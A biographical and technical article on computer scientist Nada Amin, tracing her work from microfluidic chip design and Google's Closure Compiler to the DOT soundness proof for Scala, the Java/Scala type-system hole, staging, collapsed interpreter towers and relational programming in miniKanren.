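# Nada Amin: her career and research from Scala's type system to verified AI-written code

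## Education, work at Google and the ideas behind her research

Nada Amin is an associate professor of computer science at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, where she works on programming languages. Her best-known results concern the theory behind the language Scala and a flaw she helped find in the type systems of Scala and Java. A type system is the set of rules a compiler uses to reject some faulty programs before they run. Since 2024 she has also combined tools that prove programs correct with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can write prose, code and proofs.

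### MIT, 2001 to 2008

Amin finished school in Geneva in 2001 and entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that autumn. Her curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering, with a minor in music, in May 2008 and a master of engineering that December. Between 2001 and 2008 she also spent a term at the École Polytechnique near Paris and two at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne where she later earned her doctorate.

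From 2004 to 2006 she was a tutor and lab assistant for 6.001, Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs. Hal Abelson and Gerald Sussman created the course, and from 1980 to 2007 every MIT student in electrical engineering and computer science had to take it, as Seibel recounts in *Hal Abelson Q&A*. The course used Scheme, a very small programming language, and its textbook leads students to write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for Scheme in Scheme itself. Interpreters of this kind later became one of Amin's main research subjects.

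Amin's master's thesis, *Computer-Aided Design for Multilayer Microfluidic Chips* (Amin, 2009), took up a problem from biology laboratories. Saman Amarasinghe supervised the work and Bill Thies was her mentor. A microfluidic chip automates an experiment by moving tiny amounts of liquid through channels. The chips in the thesis have two layers of soft polymer. Liquid runs through the flow layer, while channels in the control layer carry pressure. Where a wide control channel crosses a flow channel, pressure pushes the control channel into the flow channel and stops the liquid, so the crossing works as a valve. Designers drew the chips by hand and also worked out by hand which valves each step of the experiment needed. Adding a few valves meant rerouting the control channels and rebuilding the software that operated the chip.

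Amin wrote a tool, Micado, that let the designer draw the flow layer and then state only which flows the chip should support. Short descriptions combine into longer ones, so "any one of four inputs, then the left path, the right path or both, then the output" covers twelve operations. Micado then worked out where valves were needed, mainly by blocking every side branch through which liquid could leave the intended path. Finding the smallest number of control channels is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for all cases, so Micado used rules of thumb. It left some redundant valves in place because Amin could not guarantee that the chip would still work correctly if Micado removed them.

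She tried the tool on three real chips with 16 to 27 control channels each, and it routed each one in under a second after a few seconds of setup. It could not handle three features. One was a set of valves that keep cell chambers apart. Their purpose is to prevent flow, and Micado's notation could only describe flows. Amin, Thies and Amarasinghe followed the thesis with an invited conference paper, *Computer-Aided Design for Microfluidic Chips Based on Multilayer Soft Lithography*.

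The project was closer to programming languages than its title suggests. The designer wrote a precise specification of what the chip must do, and a program derived the mechanism from it. On her Harvard page, Amin now describes her goal as systems that are "correct by construction", and Micado was an early, partial attempt at something similar.

### Google, 2008 to 2011

In the summer between her two degrees, Amin interned at Google in Zürich. She improved type inference and type checking in a compiler that translated JavaScript, the language of web pages, into other JavaScript. Google released it publicly in November 2009 as the Closure Compiler.

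Translating a language into itself sounds pointless, so it helps to see what JavaScript does with a mistake. Here is a function for the absolute value of a number, its size regardless of sign:

```javascript
function abs(x) { return x < 0 ? -x : x; }
```

The function `abs` returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise, so `abs(-3)` gives 3. The call `abs("three")` should be an error, but JavaScript runs it. Comparing the text "three" with zero gives false, so the function returns the text unchanged. If another part of the program then adds 1, the result is the text "three1". The program still hasn't crashed, and the eventual failure may appear in a different file, on a user's screen.

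This is a nuisance in a program of a hundred lines, but Gmail was much larger. The slides for *Gmail*, a conference talk by Gmail engineer Adam de Boor (2010), list 9,400 lines of JavaScript at the launch in 2004, 190,000 in 2008 and 443,000 in 2010, or 978,000 with comments. Google's programmers had written all of it by hand, according to ARN (2010), which reported on the talk. In a program that size, programmers mostly call functions that someone else wrote. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gave a similar reason for using the compiler: type errors had caused bugs that many users saw.

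Closure's remedy was to have programmers state types in comments, which browsers ignore:

```javascript
/** @param {number} x
 *  @return {number} */
function abs(x) { return x < 0 ? -x : x; }
```

Now the compiler can check each call against the comment. For `abs("three")` it prints a warning that it found a string where the function requires a number. Effective TypeScript's *The Saga of the Closure Compiler, and Why TypeScript Won* (2023) gives a similar example in which the compiler still produces its output, so the programmer can ignore the warning.

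The other half of Amin's internship was type inference, which fills in types that programmers haven't written down. Google engineer Alan Leung gives an example in his slide deck *Closure Compiler*. A variable x holds a random fruit. Inside a branch that runs only when x is an apple, the program copies x into y and passes y to a function that accepts only apples. No comment gives the type of y, but the compiler can infer from the condition that y must be an apple. Without such inference, programmers would have to annotate nearly every variable or put up with many false alarms.

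The compiler also made programs smaller, which mattered because a browser has to download code before running it. Closure shortened names, removed code that could never run and replaced calls to small functions with their contents. In Leung's example, a calendar widget shrank from 701 kilobytes to 33. If the compiler shortened a name that an outside program also used, the two programs no longer worked together, so programmers had to list all such names in a separate file. Effective TypeScript attributes Closure's failure to spread to bad timing and to this requirement, which made the method worthwhile only if every library in a project followed Closure's conventions. Programmers instead adopted Microsoft's TypeScript, which checks types and leaves the shrinking to other tools. Google's own engineers also moved to TypeScript but kept Closure for making files smaller.

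Amin improved the type checker but did not invent it. In Wealthfront's *Closure Compiler* (2009), a former Gmail engineer recalled designing and building the type system, and Google's *Introducing Closure Tools* (2009) credits hundreds of employees with contributions to the tools as a whole. De Boor's slides list "better type checking" among the compiler's advances in 2008, the year of Amin's internship, but give no names. Her CV mentions a bonus, awarded by colleagues, for work that benefited "numerous projects including all of Google Apps".

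She returned to Zürich as a full-time Gmail engineer from 2009 to 2011. She worked on compiler infrastructure for Gmail and Google's other office applications. Much of her other work was on speed, including tools to find out why Gmail was slow and efforts to address the delays in sending a message and loading the page. Gmail let users choose visual themes, and its servers had to compile a style sheet, the file that sets colours and layout, for each theme. This took 5% of all the processor time in Gmail's cluster until a team that included Amin reduced it to a negligible amount. In 2011 she left for a doctorate at EPFL. An alumni profile, Petersen's *In academia I have more intellectual freedom* (2022), takes its title from her reason for preferring university life.

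### Types, tests and proofs

One lesson on de Boor's slides is "Type-checking is important and possible". Type checking is also limited, and most of Amin's later research aims either to make it trustworthy or to go beyond it.

Suppose its type is "takes a whole number, returns a whole number". A type checker can confirm, without running the code, that the function matches this type. If x is a whole number, so is −x, so both branches return whole numbers. The checker also rejects any call that passes in text.

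This reasoning is deliberately cautious. If we added a line to the function that returns the text "oops" when x is both above and below zero, that line could never run. An ordinary type checker would still reject the function, because it looks at the type of each branch without checking whether the program can reach it. More generally, Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript, wrote in his post *static analysis ftw* (2010) that a type checker will reject some programs that would have behaved well on every possible input. He thought this explained much of the appeal of languages without such checks.

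In exchange, if all goes well, programmers get soundness. A type system is sound if every program it accepts behaves as its types specify. If a sound checker accepts the function above, no input will ever make it return text. Soundness covers every program that anyone could write in the language, so establishing it takes a mathematical proof rather than testing. A single accepted program that misbehaves is enough to refute it.

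Even a sound type system guarantees little about whether the answer is right. A function that ignores x and always returns 0 also takes a whole number and returns a whole number.

A test can catch that faulty function, because it doesn't return 3 when given 3. But the test covers only the input that somebody thought to try. A function that always returns 3 would pass, and so would one that returns x unchanged, which is wrong for every negative number.

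Formal verification covers all inputs at once. It means proving, by machine-checked mathematics, that a program meets its specification. A verifier is a tool that checks such proofs, largely automatically, and Dafny is a programming language with specifications and a verifier built in. The Dafny project names teams at Amazon among its industrial users. In Dafny the function could look like this:

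```dafny
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
  ensures y == x || y == -x
{
  if x < 0 { return -x; }
  return x;
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification, which says that the result y must not be negative and must equal either x or −x. The rest is ordinary code. Dafny checks the two paths through it separately. If x is below zero, the result is −x, which is positive, so both conditions hold. Otherwise x is at least zero and the result is x, so both hold again. These two cases cover every whole number, so the proof is complete without running the program.

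Now delete the second condition, so that the specification requires only that the result is not negative. The correct function still passes. So does this one:

```dafny
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  return 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts it, and rightly, since zero is not negative. The proof is valid and the program is useless. The fault lies in the specification, which was too weak to say what an absolute value is. Here is how the different checks fare against several candidates:

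| What the function returns | Type | Test: Abs(3) is 3 | "Not negative" only | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x if x is below zero, otherwise x | accepted | passes | accepted | accepted |
| always 0 | accepted | fails | accepted | rejected |
| x unchanged | accepted | passes | rejected | rejected |
| always 3 | accepted | passes | accepted | rejected |

The last row is the worrying one, because a function that always returns 3 passes the type checker, the test and the weak specification.

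A weak specification also causes trouble for anyone who uses the function. When Dafny checks code that calls a method such as `Abs`, it relies only on the method's specification and ignores its body. In an example from *Software Specification*, a set of Técnico Lisboa course slides, Dafny has only the "not negative" condition, so it cannot prove that `Abs(3)` is 3, even though the method's body computes it. The example has to assume the fact instead.

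Dafny's introductory guide, *Getting Started with Dafny*, states that Dafny proves that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" It argues that a specification is usually shorter and easier to get right than the code it describes. That is doubtful for the absolute value, where the two are about the same length, but more plausible for something like sorting, where "the same items, in order" can describe hundreds of lines of intricate code.

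A proof also depends on how the specification models the machine. Dafny's `int` can be a whole number of any size. Java's `int` has 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart, and negating it in Java gives back the same negative number. The same code that Dafny has just proved correct is therefore wrong in Java for one input out of more than four billion. A test would probably miss that input, but Dafny would reject the code if the programmer had declared the 32-bit range.

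A verifier, like a type system, must be sound. If it accepts false proofs, its approval doesn't show that a program is correct. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, uses a small trusted program called the kernel to check every proof. The proof can come from an LLM or from elaborate software with bugs, because the kernel should still reject it if it is faulty. However, neither Lean's kernel nor Dafny's verifier can check whether "not negative" was all that the programmer wanted.

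## EPFL, 2011 to 2017: the Scala team and Dependent Object Types

Scala is a programming language that Martin Odersky designed at EPFL and first released in 2004. It combines object-oriented programming, where objects bundle data with the methods that work on it, and functional programming, where functions compute new values instead of changing old ones. Scala programs usually run on the Java Virtual Machine (JVM), which also runs Java programs.

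Odersky's group, the Programming Methods Laboratory, developed Scala and its compiler and studied the theory behind them. Amin joined it as a doctoral student in 2011 and stayed until 2017. She lists three years, 2012 to 2014, as a teaching assistant for Functional Programming Principles in Scala, which EPFL offered online through Coursera, and one year for its sequel on reactive programming. Some of her early papers with the group described a way to write JavaScript inside Scala and a system for checking that methods have no side effects. In her thesis, she took on the larger problem of whether the core of Scala's type system is sound.

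### Types that belong to objects

Scala objects can contain types as well as data and methods. Amin (2016), in *Dependent Object Types*, her doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a small zoo:

```scala
trait Animal { a =>
  type Food
  def gets: a.Food
  def eats(food: a.Food): Unit
}
```

A trait describes what a kind of object must have. Every animal has a type called `Food`, a method that fetches food and a method that eats it. The name `a` stands for the animal itself, so `a.Food` means "the food of this particular animal". A type named through an object in this way is called a path-dependent type.

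Cows set `Food` to grass and lions set it to meat. A cow also counts as meat, so the lion `leo` may eat the cow `milka`. If `pet` is typed only as an animal, the compiler rejects `pet.eats(milka)`, because `pet` could be a cow. It also rejects `pet.eats(leo.gets)`, because `leo.Food` and `pet.Food` are different types. But it accepts `pet.eats(pet.gets)`, because whatever an animal fetches is by definition its own food. Programmers can use the same technique to stop two parts of a program from mixing up data that look alike from outside but have different internal structures.

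A type member can also have bounds. In `type Food >: Grass <: Plant`, the lower bound of `Food` is `Grass` and the upper bound is `Plant`. The symbol `<:` means "is a subtype of", and S is a subtype of T if a program can use any S where it needs a T. `Any`, also called Top, is the type of all values, and `Nothing`, also called Bottom, is a type with no values. A plain `type Food` has `Nothing` as its lower bound and `Any` as its upper bound, so it could be any type.

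### Looking for a small enough language

To prove a type system sound, researchers usually define a calculus, a miniature language that keeps only the features they want to study. Earlier calculi for Scala had tried to keep too many features. Odersky and colleagues published νObj in 2003 with a soundness result that had not been machine-checked. Featherweight Scala, from 2006, left soundness for future work, and nobody established it for Scalina, from 2008. Adriaan Moors, one of Scalina's designers, warned Amin about "the DOT curse" when she started.

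DOT, short for Dependent Object Types, leaves out classes and inheritance and puts objects with type members at the centre. Much of the rest of Scala can then be translated into it. A list of strings, for example, becomes a list whose type member `Elem` equals `String`. In the thesis version, types take eight forms, shown here in notation close to Scala's:

| Form | Values it describes |
|---|---|
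| `Any` | all values |
| `Nothing` | no values |
| `{ type A >: S <: U }` | objects with a type member A between S and U |
| `{ def m(x: S): T }` | objects with a method m that takes an S and returns a T |
| `x.A` | values of the type that the object x holds under the name A |
| `S ∧ T` | values that belong to both S and T |
| `S ∨ T` | values that belong to S, to T or to both |
| `{ z => T }` | objects of type T, where T can refer to the object itself as z |

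Work on DOT began in 2007, according to *The Essence of Dependent Object Types* (Amin, Grütter, Odersky and colleagues, 2016). Amin, Moors and Odersky published the first version in 2012 and proposed it as a new foundation for Scala, but they did not yet have a soundness proof. Their workshop paper was called *Dependent Object Types*, the same title as the later thesis.

They had first tried the standard method, which has two parts, progress and preservation. Progress means that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step. Preservation means that it is still well-typed after that step. If both hold, a well-typed program can never get stuck on an invalid operation, such as calling a method that an object lacks.

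Preservation turned out to be false. When a program calls a method, the actual argument often has a more precise type than the method asked for, as when a method that accepts any animal receives a cow. In the 2012 calculus, this extra precision, which should have been harmless, could leave two types defined in terms of each other, so the type checker could no longer work out what either contained. The counterexamples still ran to completion, so they ruled out this way of proving DOT sound but did not show that it was unsound. Amin and her co-authors tried to patch the calculus, but the patched version allowed programs that could go wrong when run. "We're open to ideas!" they wrote. They had begun another kind of proof, using a technique called logical relations, but had not finished it.

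In the summer of 2013 Amin spent two weeks at Microsoft Research in Redmond at the invitation of Rustan Leino, the creator of Dafny. She gave a talk there called "How to write your next POPL paper in Dafny"; POPL is a leading conference on programming language theory. In 2014 she, Leino and Tiark Rompf published *Computing with an SMT Solver*. It covers how to make an SMT solver, the automatic reasoning engine that Dafny relies on, evaluate functions on concrete inputs as well as reason about them in general.

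### Bad bounds

The main obstacle to proving DOT sound was that type members can have contradictory bounds. Suppose x has a type member A whose lower bound is `Any` and whose upper bound is `Nothing`. Then for any two types S and T:

S <: Any <: x.A <: Nothing <: T

Every type is a subtype of `Any`, and `Nothing` is a subtype of every type. The bounds supply the two middle links, so every type is a subtype of every other, and the type checker would accept a string wherever a program needs a number.

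Rejecting type members whose lower bound is not a subtype of their upper bound doesn't solve the problem, because good bounds can combine into bad ones. In an example from Odersky (2016), one trait sets A to `String` and another sets it to `Int`. Each trait is fine alone, but a type that combines them requires A to equal both.

A compiler could catch that case, but it is less likely to catch a contradiction when part of the information arrives later. Suppose a method takes an object x and uses the type `x.A ∧ { type B = Int }`. A check on the method alone would pass, because `x.A` is still unknown. If `x.A` turns out to be `{ type B = String }`, B has to be both a number and a string. Contradictory definitions can also be used to "prove" their own consistency, which Odersky compares to a mathematical theory that assumes true = false.

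In *Foundations of Path-Dependent Types* (2014), Amin, Rompf and Odersky started instead with µDOT, a calculus so small that its bounds always stay good, and gave it a machine-checked safety proof. They then examined whether two important properties survived when they added features back. Transitivity means that if S is a subtype of T and T is a subtype of U, then S is a subtype of U. Narrowing means that anything that holds for an arbitrary animal still holds once the animal turns out to be a cow. Adding intersections and unions, or allowing programmers to refine an existing type with extra requirements, broke at least one of these properties. Scala programmers refine types all the time, so the proof for µDOT fell far short of covering Scala's core.

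### Why the proof works anyway

Rompf had shared an office with Amin at EPFL. He worked mainly on staging, in which one program generates another, faster one. Amin credits him with rescuing her from the DOT curse more than once. They made progress by defining what DOT programs do with an interpreter written in the proof assistant Coq. This separated the values in a running program from the assumptions a type checker makes about code that may never run.

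Consider this function, in Scala notation and with strings and whole numbers added to DOT:

```scala
def convert(x: { type A >: String <: Int }, s: String): Int = s
```

The function is declared to return a number but returns a string. DOT's rules allow this because, inside the function, `String` is a subtype of `x.A`, which is a subtype of `Int`. But calling the function requires an actual object for x, and in DOT a new object must set each type member to one exact type. Setting A to `String` violates the upper bound, setting it to `Int` violates the lower one, and no other type works either. Another function could pass along an x that it received as a parameter, but that function would first have to be called with a real object, so the faulty line never runs.

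If the object exists, its type member lies between the two bounds, so the lower bound must be a subtype of the upper. Amin therefore stopped trying to rule out bad bounds. The proof allows them in code that cannot run and requires well-behaved subtyping only when a method is called, at which point every variable stands for an existing object. This depends on evaluating arguments before a call. If a function could start before x had been computed, its body might run without an object to guarantee that the bounds are consistent.

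The rule that new objects must give exact types is also essential. Without it, an object could declare A with `Any` as its lower bound and `Nothing` as its upper bound. The type checker would then have to confirm that `Any` is a subtype of `Nothing`, but it could use the object's own bounds to do so and would accept the contradictory declaration.

Rompf and Amin circulated a proof in a technical report in October 2015. Amin, Grütter, Odersky and colleagues published a proof for a slightly different version in 2016, in a volume for the 60th birthday of the computer scientist Philip Wadler. Rompf and Amin published their full account, *Type Soundness for Dependent Object Types (DOT)*, in November 2016. All these proofs were machine-checked. As Odersky summarizes the theorem, if a program has type T and finishes, its result is a value of type T.

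Amin's thesis, dated 12 December 2016, shows how to reach DOT in small steps from System F<: (pronounced "F sub"), a calculus that researchers had studied for decades. In F<:, a function can take a type as a parameter and place an upper bound on it.

1. Amin first adds lower bounds, which already makes bad bounds possible.
2. She then replaces type parameters with ordinary parameters that hold a type. To use that type, a program has to name it through the parameter, so path-dependent types appear.
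3. She adds intersections and unions.
4. Finally, she gathers functions and types into objects that can refer to themselves.

The early versions of DOT started from Scala and needed many special rules. This approach needs fewer, and it shows that path-dependent types are a modest generalisation of something familiar. It does not show that Scala is sound, because Scala has `null`, inheritance and values computed only when needed, all of which DOT leaves out.

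### Null and the hole in Java and Scala

In both Java and Scala, `null` means "no object here", yet a program can use it wherever it needs an object of any type. That is exactly what DOT's proof cannot allow, because `null` can take the place of a witness without having any type members. Amin met Ross Tate of Cornell University through a working group on language design, and together they turned this gap in the proof into working programs. Here is a shortened version of the Scala program by Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*:

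```scala
trait Lower[T] { type M >: T }
trait Upper[U] { type M <: U }

def coerce[T, U](t: T): U = {
  def up(p: Lower[T], x: T): p.M = x
  val both: Lower[T] with Upper[U] = null
  up(both, t)
}

val word: String = coerce[Integer, String](0)
```

The variable `both` should hold an object whose type member M is a supertype of T and a subtype of U. When T is `Integer` and U is `String`, no such object can exist, but the compiler accepts `null`. The function `up` returns its argument unchanged and gives it the type `p.M`, which is allowed because T is a subtype of M. In the call, that type becomes `both.M`, which is a subtype of U. So `coerce` takes a whole number and returns it as a string. The same function can turn any type into any other without a cast, the explicit instruction programmers use to override the type checker.

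Java has no path-dependent types, so it might seem immune. But since 2004 it has had generics, which are types with parameters, such as `List<String>`. It also has wildcards, written `?`, which stand for an unknown type. The crucial lines of the Java program are these:

```java
class Constrain<A, B extends A> {}
Constrain<U, ? super T> c = null;
```

The wildcard `? super T` stands for an unknown supertype of T. The class declaration requires the second parameter to be a subtype of the first, so the compiler infers that the unknown type is also a subtype of U. As before, this places a type between T and U, and the only evidence for it is `null`. The rest of the program uses this type to treat a T as a U. One widely used Java 8 compiler accepted the program. The Eclipse compiler and a preview of Java 9 happened to reject it because they solved the constraints in a different order, but both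 accepted a variant.

When the programs run, they stop with an error at the point where the number should become a string. The JVM does not support generics, so the Java compiler removes the type parameters and inserts run-time checks. One of these checks catches the mistake before it can corrupt memory. In *Java is Unsound*, an account for programmers, Tate calls this "good luck". Java's designers had added the checks so that new code would work with code written before generics. Tate argues that if they had built generics into the JVM and dropped the checks, an attacker could have treated any object as an array of numbers, read its raw bytes and gone on to inject code.

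The hole had been there for 12 years. Researchers had repeatedly proved parts of Java sound, and Odersky and Wadler had co-written a 1998 proposal for adding generics to the language. Many of the later proofs built on Featherweight Java, a calculus from 2001 that left out `null` because it seemed uninteresting. The omission did no harm until other researchers added wildcards to the calculus. Amin and Tate point out that checking those proofs by machine would not have helped, because the proofs were about a language without `null`. Geoffrey Washburn had reported the hole in Scala in 2008, but the developers put off fixing it and did not see how much it mattered.

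Removing `null` from the languages would not be enough to make them sound. In Java, a program can read a field before the constructor has filled it in, with the same effect. Amin also found Scala programs that break soundness without `null`. In one, an object has two type members whose bounds refer to each other. Scala 2.11.8 uses each bound to justify the other, although together they make `Any` a subtype of `Nothing`. DOT prevents this circular reasoning by requiring exact types.

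In 2016 the Java team planned a fix but had not yet chosen among options that included rejecting the suspicious calls and adding checks for `null`. The Scala team had found more holes like this one, saw no principled solution to all of them and postponed the matter, relying on the JVM to catch bad cases. Amin thought future versions of Scala should record in a value's type whether it can be `null`.

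### From DOT to Scala 3

By then DOT was influencing Scala's design. Odersky wrote in February 2016 that the internal data structures of Dotty, the compiler that later became Scala 3, closely resembled DOT. At that time Dotty also translated type parameters into type members, as the calculus does. Odersky expected the proof to help in testing other parts of Scala too, because it made clear which conditions soundness depends on.

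Other researchers have since extended DOT and looked for easier proofs. *Mutable WadlerFest DOT* (2016) added data that a program can change. *A Simple Soundness Proof for Dependent Object Types* (2017), by Marianna Rapoport and colleagues, separates the reasoning about types from the reasoning about running programs, which makes it easier to add a feature without redoing the whole proof. The version of DOT in Amin's thesis allows types such as `x.A` but not `x.y.A`, where the type belongs to an object inside another object. Scala programmers routinely use these longer paths, and *A Path To DOT* (2019) extended the calculus to cover them. In *Scala Step-by-Step*, Giarrusso, Stefanesco and colleagues later proved a version of DOT sound with logical relations, the technique that Amin, Moors and Odersky had been trying to make work in 2012.

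## Cambridge and Harvard from 2017: programs that run and modify programs

Amin left EPFL in 2017. Her CV lists a stay at TU Darmstadt in Germany that year, then two years at Cambridge as University Lecturer in Programming Languages. There she mainly researched generative programming, which she described as "writing programs that write programs" in an interview with Hailu and Jia for *Nada Amin To Join Harvard Computer Science Faculty*. She moved to Harvard in autumn 2019. Salil Vadhan, a co-chair of computer science there, called her "a rising star" and pointed to the bug in Java. His department also needed faculty in programming languages, which was "severely understaffed."

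Harvard SEAS's *Nada Amin joins SEAS faculty* describes her aim as making programming easier, faster and safer, and her lab still uses those three words. "Safer" refers to types and verification, as in her work on DOT. "Faster" refers to programs that generate or modify other programs, and "easier" to letting more people program, partly through machine learning.

### Staging

Staging, Rompf's main subject at EPFL, makes a general program faster by specialising it for one job. *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (Amin and Rompf, 2018) introduces staging with a function that tests whether a list begins with a given pattern. The function is written in the notation of Lisp, the family of languages that includes Scheme. Inside the parentheses, a function's name comes before its arguments, so `(+ 1 2)` is 3. `car` is the first item of a list, `cdr` is the rest, `null?` tests whether a list is empty,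 and `#t` and `#f` are true and false.

```scheme
(define (matches pattern items)
  (if (null? pattern) #t
  (if (null? items) #f
  (if (eq? (car pattern) (car items))
      (matches (cdr pattern) (cdr items))
      #f))))
```

If the pattern is always `(a b)`, this function wastes time taking it apart on every call. A staged version takes it apart once and generates something like this:

```scheme
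(define (starts-with-ab items)
  (if (null? items) #f
  (if (eq? 'a (car items))
      (if (null? (cdr items)) #f
          (eq? 'b (car (cdr items))))
      #f)))
```

The pattern is no longer a separate piece of data, and the recursion is gone. To get this result, the programmer uses an operator called `lift` to mark the values that belong in the generated program. Operations such as `if` and `eq?` then compute a result immediately when given ordinary values, and produce more code when given pieces of code.

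Rompf and Odersky had already built Lightweight Modular Staging, a staging library for Scala that uses types to mark when each value is computed. An `Int` is a number available when the generator runs, while a `Rep[Int]` is code that will produce a number later.

The generated program can also be in a different language. Programmers write most web servers and databases in C because it is fast, but a C program can read or overwrite memory it should not, and attackers exploit these errors. In *LMS-Verify* (2017), Amin and Rompf used Scala to generate C code along with annotations that state what each function requires and guarantees. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then checked the code against the annotations.

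Their main example was a parser for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. About 300 lines of Scala, plus seven lines of annotations, produced 2,630 lines of C. Frama-C took 11 minutes to check the C code. The parser handled about 1.00 million requests per second, compared with 0.94 million for the handwritten parser in the web server nginx.

Frama-C proved that the parser stays within its own memory and that its arithmetic never overflows. It did not prove that the parser reads HTTP correctly, and a parser that rejected every message could pass the same check. Amin and Rompf did not verify the generator, so Frama-C has to check every new C program the generator produces, which can be slow. When they generated C code to match text patterns, the code for the longest pattern took 80 minutes to verify.

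### Collapsing a tower of interpreters

The function `matches` is a small interpreter, and the pattern is the program it runs. Specialising it to one pattern turned that pattern into direct code, which is what a compiler does. Yoshihiko Futamura described this connection between interpreters and compilers in 1971.

Interpreters are slow because they do a lot of work around each useful operation. To compute `(- n 1)`, an interpreter has to recognise a subtraction, look up `n` and only then subtract. If a second interpreter is running the first, each of those steps takes several steps of its own. If every layer makes a program ten times slower, three layers make it a thousand times slower. Such stacks do occur. Amin and Rompf give the example of a Python program running on a runtime for x86 processors, with the x86 processor emulated in JavaScript on an ARM chip.

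One could stage each interpreter separately. But then every language in the stack would need its own code generator, and the user's program would go through one translation after another. Amin and Rompf found a way to do it in a single pass:

1. Write an evaluator, the core of an interpreter, with an extra parameter called `maybe-lift`. Apply this parameter to every number, function and pair that the evaluator creates.
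2. To get an interpreter, set `maybe-lift` to a function that returns its argument unchanged.
3. To get a compiler, set it to `lift`. The same evaluator now generates code instead of running the program.
4. In a stack, use the compiler setting only for the interpreter that handles the user's program. The interpreters underneath run normally and hand its code-generating commands down to the base language, which carries them out.

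The lower interpreters still do all their slow work, but only once, during compilation. The output contains only the operations of the user's program.

Amin and Rompf demonstrated this with Pink, a small Lisp-like language whose evaluator is about two dozen lines of Pink. A factorial program gives 24 for the input 4 whether it runs on one, two or three stacked copies of the evaluator. When the last copy is set to compile, the output is the factorial program itself, with no interpreter code left in it. They state that this holds for every Pink program and any number of layers, but they support the claim with experiments rather than a formal proof.

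Changing the evaluator also changes the compiler produced from it. In one example, a one-line change made the evaluator log every use of a variable named `n`, and the compiled factorial program then contained three extra logging instructions. To build a tool that rewrites programs, a programmer can therefore write an interpreter with the desired behaviour, which is often easier.

In a small benchmark, the compiled factorial of 9 ran 15.5 times as fast as the interpreted one. The Python example remains a goal because all the interpreters in the experiments were for closely related functional languages. Amin and Rompf leave stacks of independent languages to future work.

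### Running programs backwards

Amin also works with William Byrd of the University of Alabama at Birmingham on relational programming, which does not distinguish between input and output. A relation connects several values, and the programmer can leave any of them unknown. Byrd is also a co-author of VerMCTS, Amin's later system that pairs a language model with a verifier.

The function `append` joins two lists. Given `(a)` and `(b c)`, it returns `(a b c)`. In miniKanren, a relational language that Byrd helped to develop, a programmer can supply only the result `(a b c)` and ask which pairs of lists produce it. There are four answers, because the split can come before `a`, after `a`, after `b` or after `c`.

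An interpreter connects a program to its result, so it too can be a relation. Then the unknown can be part of the program. Ballantyne, Sanna and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage Relational Programming*, a group that includes Byrd and Amin, remove one expression from the definition of `append`:

```scheme
(define (append xs ys)
  (if (null? xs)
      ys
      (cons ??? (append (cdr xs) ys))))
```

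Here `cons` puts an item at the front of a list. They also supply three examples of what the function should do:

- Joining two empty lists gives an empty list.
- Joining `(a)` and `(b)` gives `(a b)`.
- Joining `(c d)` and `(e f)` gives `(c d e f)`.

The first example doesn't constrain the missing expression, because the function returns `ys` before reaching it. In the second, the expression has to produce `a`, so either the constant `a` or the first item of `xs` would work. The third example rules out the constant, because the expression has to produce `c` and then `d`. miniKanren finds `(car xs)`, which is correct. But the examples test only a few inputs, and with fewer examples the search could return a program that is wrong for other inputs.

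The same method turns a proof checker into a prover. The programmer writes an ordinary function that checks proofs, then runs it with the proof left unknown and the answer required to be "valid". Similarly, Amin, Byrd and Rompf write in *Prolog-Style Meta-Programming miniKanren* that a type checker written as a relation may also be able to infer types.

All this is slow, because the search runs through an interpreter. Ballantyne and colleagues therefore added staging to miniKanren. It compiles the known parts of the program and leaves the interpreter to deal only with the gaps. These are some of their measurements:

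| Task | Unstaged | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap in `append`, 100 times | 0.20 s | 0.08 s |
| Complete part of a Fibonacci function, 1,000 times | 46 s | 0.9 s |
| Find a text pattern that matches a given string, 10 times | 77 s | 0.4 s |
| Prove a statement that needs a long chain of steps | over 5 min | 1.1 s |
| Find an unknown number of repetitions, 1,000 times | 0.24 s | 0.29 s |

Where both versions finished, staging sped up ordinary functions run as relations by a factor of 7 to 87. The speedup was 6 to 178 times for tasks that involved a further interpreter, such as the proof checker, and 2 to 49 times for programs with gaps. The last task in the table got slower because the staged code needed the unknown number in advance.

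These figures come from single runs on one laptop and leave out the time staging takes. Staging the proof checker took 325 milliseconds, while the easiest proof took only 22 milliseconds without staging. Staging saves time overall when a search is hard or when many searches use the same generated code.

Staging reduces the computation in each step but doesn't change the search strategy. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes a way to store answers so that miniKanren doesn't have to search for them again, and presents this as complementary to staging.

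### Programs that change their own rules

A reflective program can inspect and change the rules by which it runs. Amin has been interested in this idea since at least her time as a doctoral student. In 2014 she gave a talk called *Programming Should Eat Itself* at Strange Loop, a conference in St. Louis. While at EPFL she also wrote *Collapsing a Reflective Tower*, a design document for what became the language Purple.

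Purple is the second language in *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters*. It follows Black, which Kenichi Asai and colleagues published in 1996, and both have a reflective tower. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, the interpreter that runs that interpreter is at level 2, and so on without end. Programs can still finish because Purple creates a level only when a program needs it and otherwise uses built-in rules.

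In Amin and Rompf's example, a function computes Fibonacci numbers and returns 13 for the input 7. The program then moves up a level and changes the rule for reading variables, so that every use of `n` adds one to a counter. The function still returns 13, but the counter reaches 102, because the calculation takes 41 calls and each reads `n` two or three times.

Asai had shown in 2014 how to compile functions in Black, but only under the original rules. Purple can compile functions under rules that the user has changed, so the compiled Fibonacci function contains the instructions for counting. If the program later restores the old rule, the function keeps counting until somebody compiles it again.

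Compiling made the factorial of 9 run 234 times as fast in Purple, a much bigger gain than in Pink. But interpreted Purple was extremely slow, and compiled Purple took about as long as interpreted Pink.

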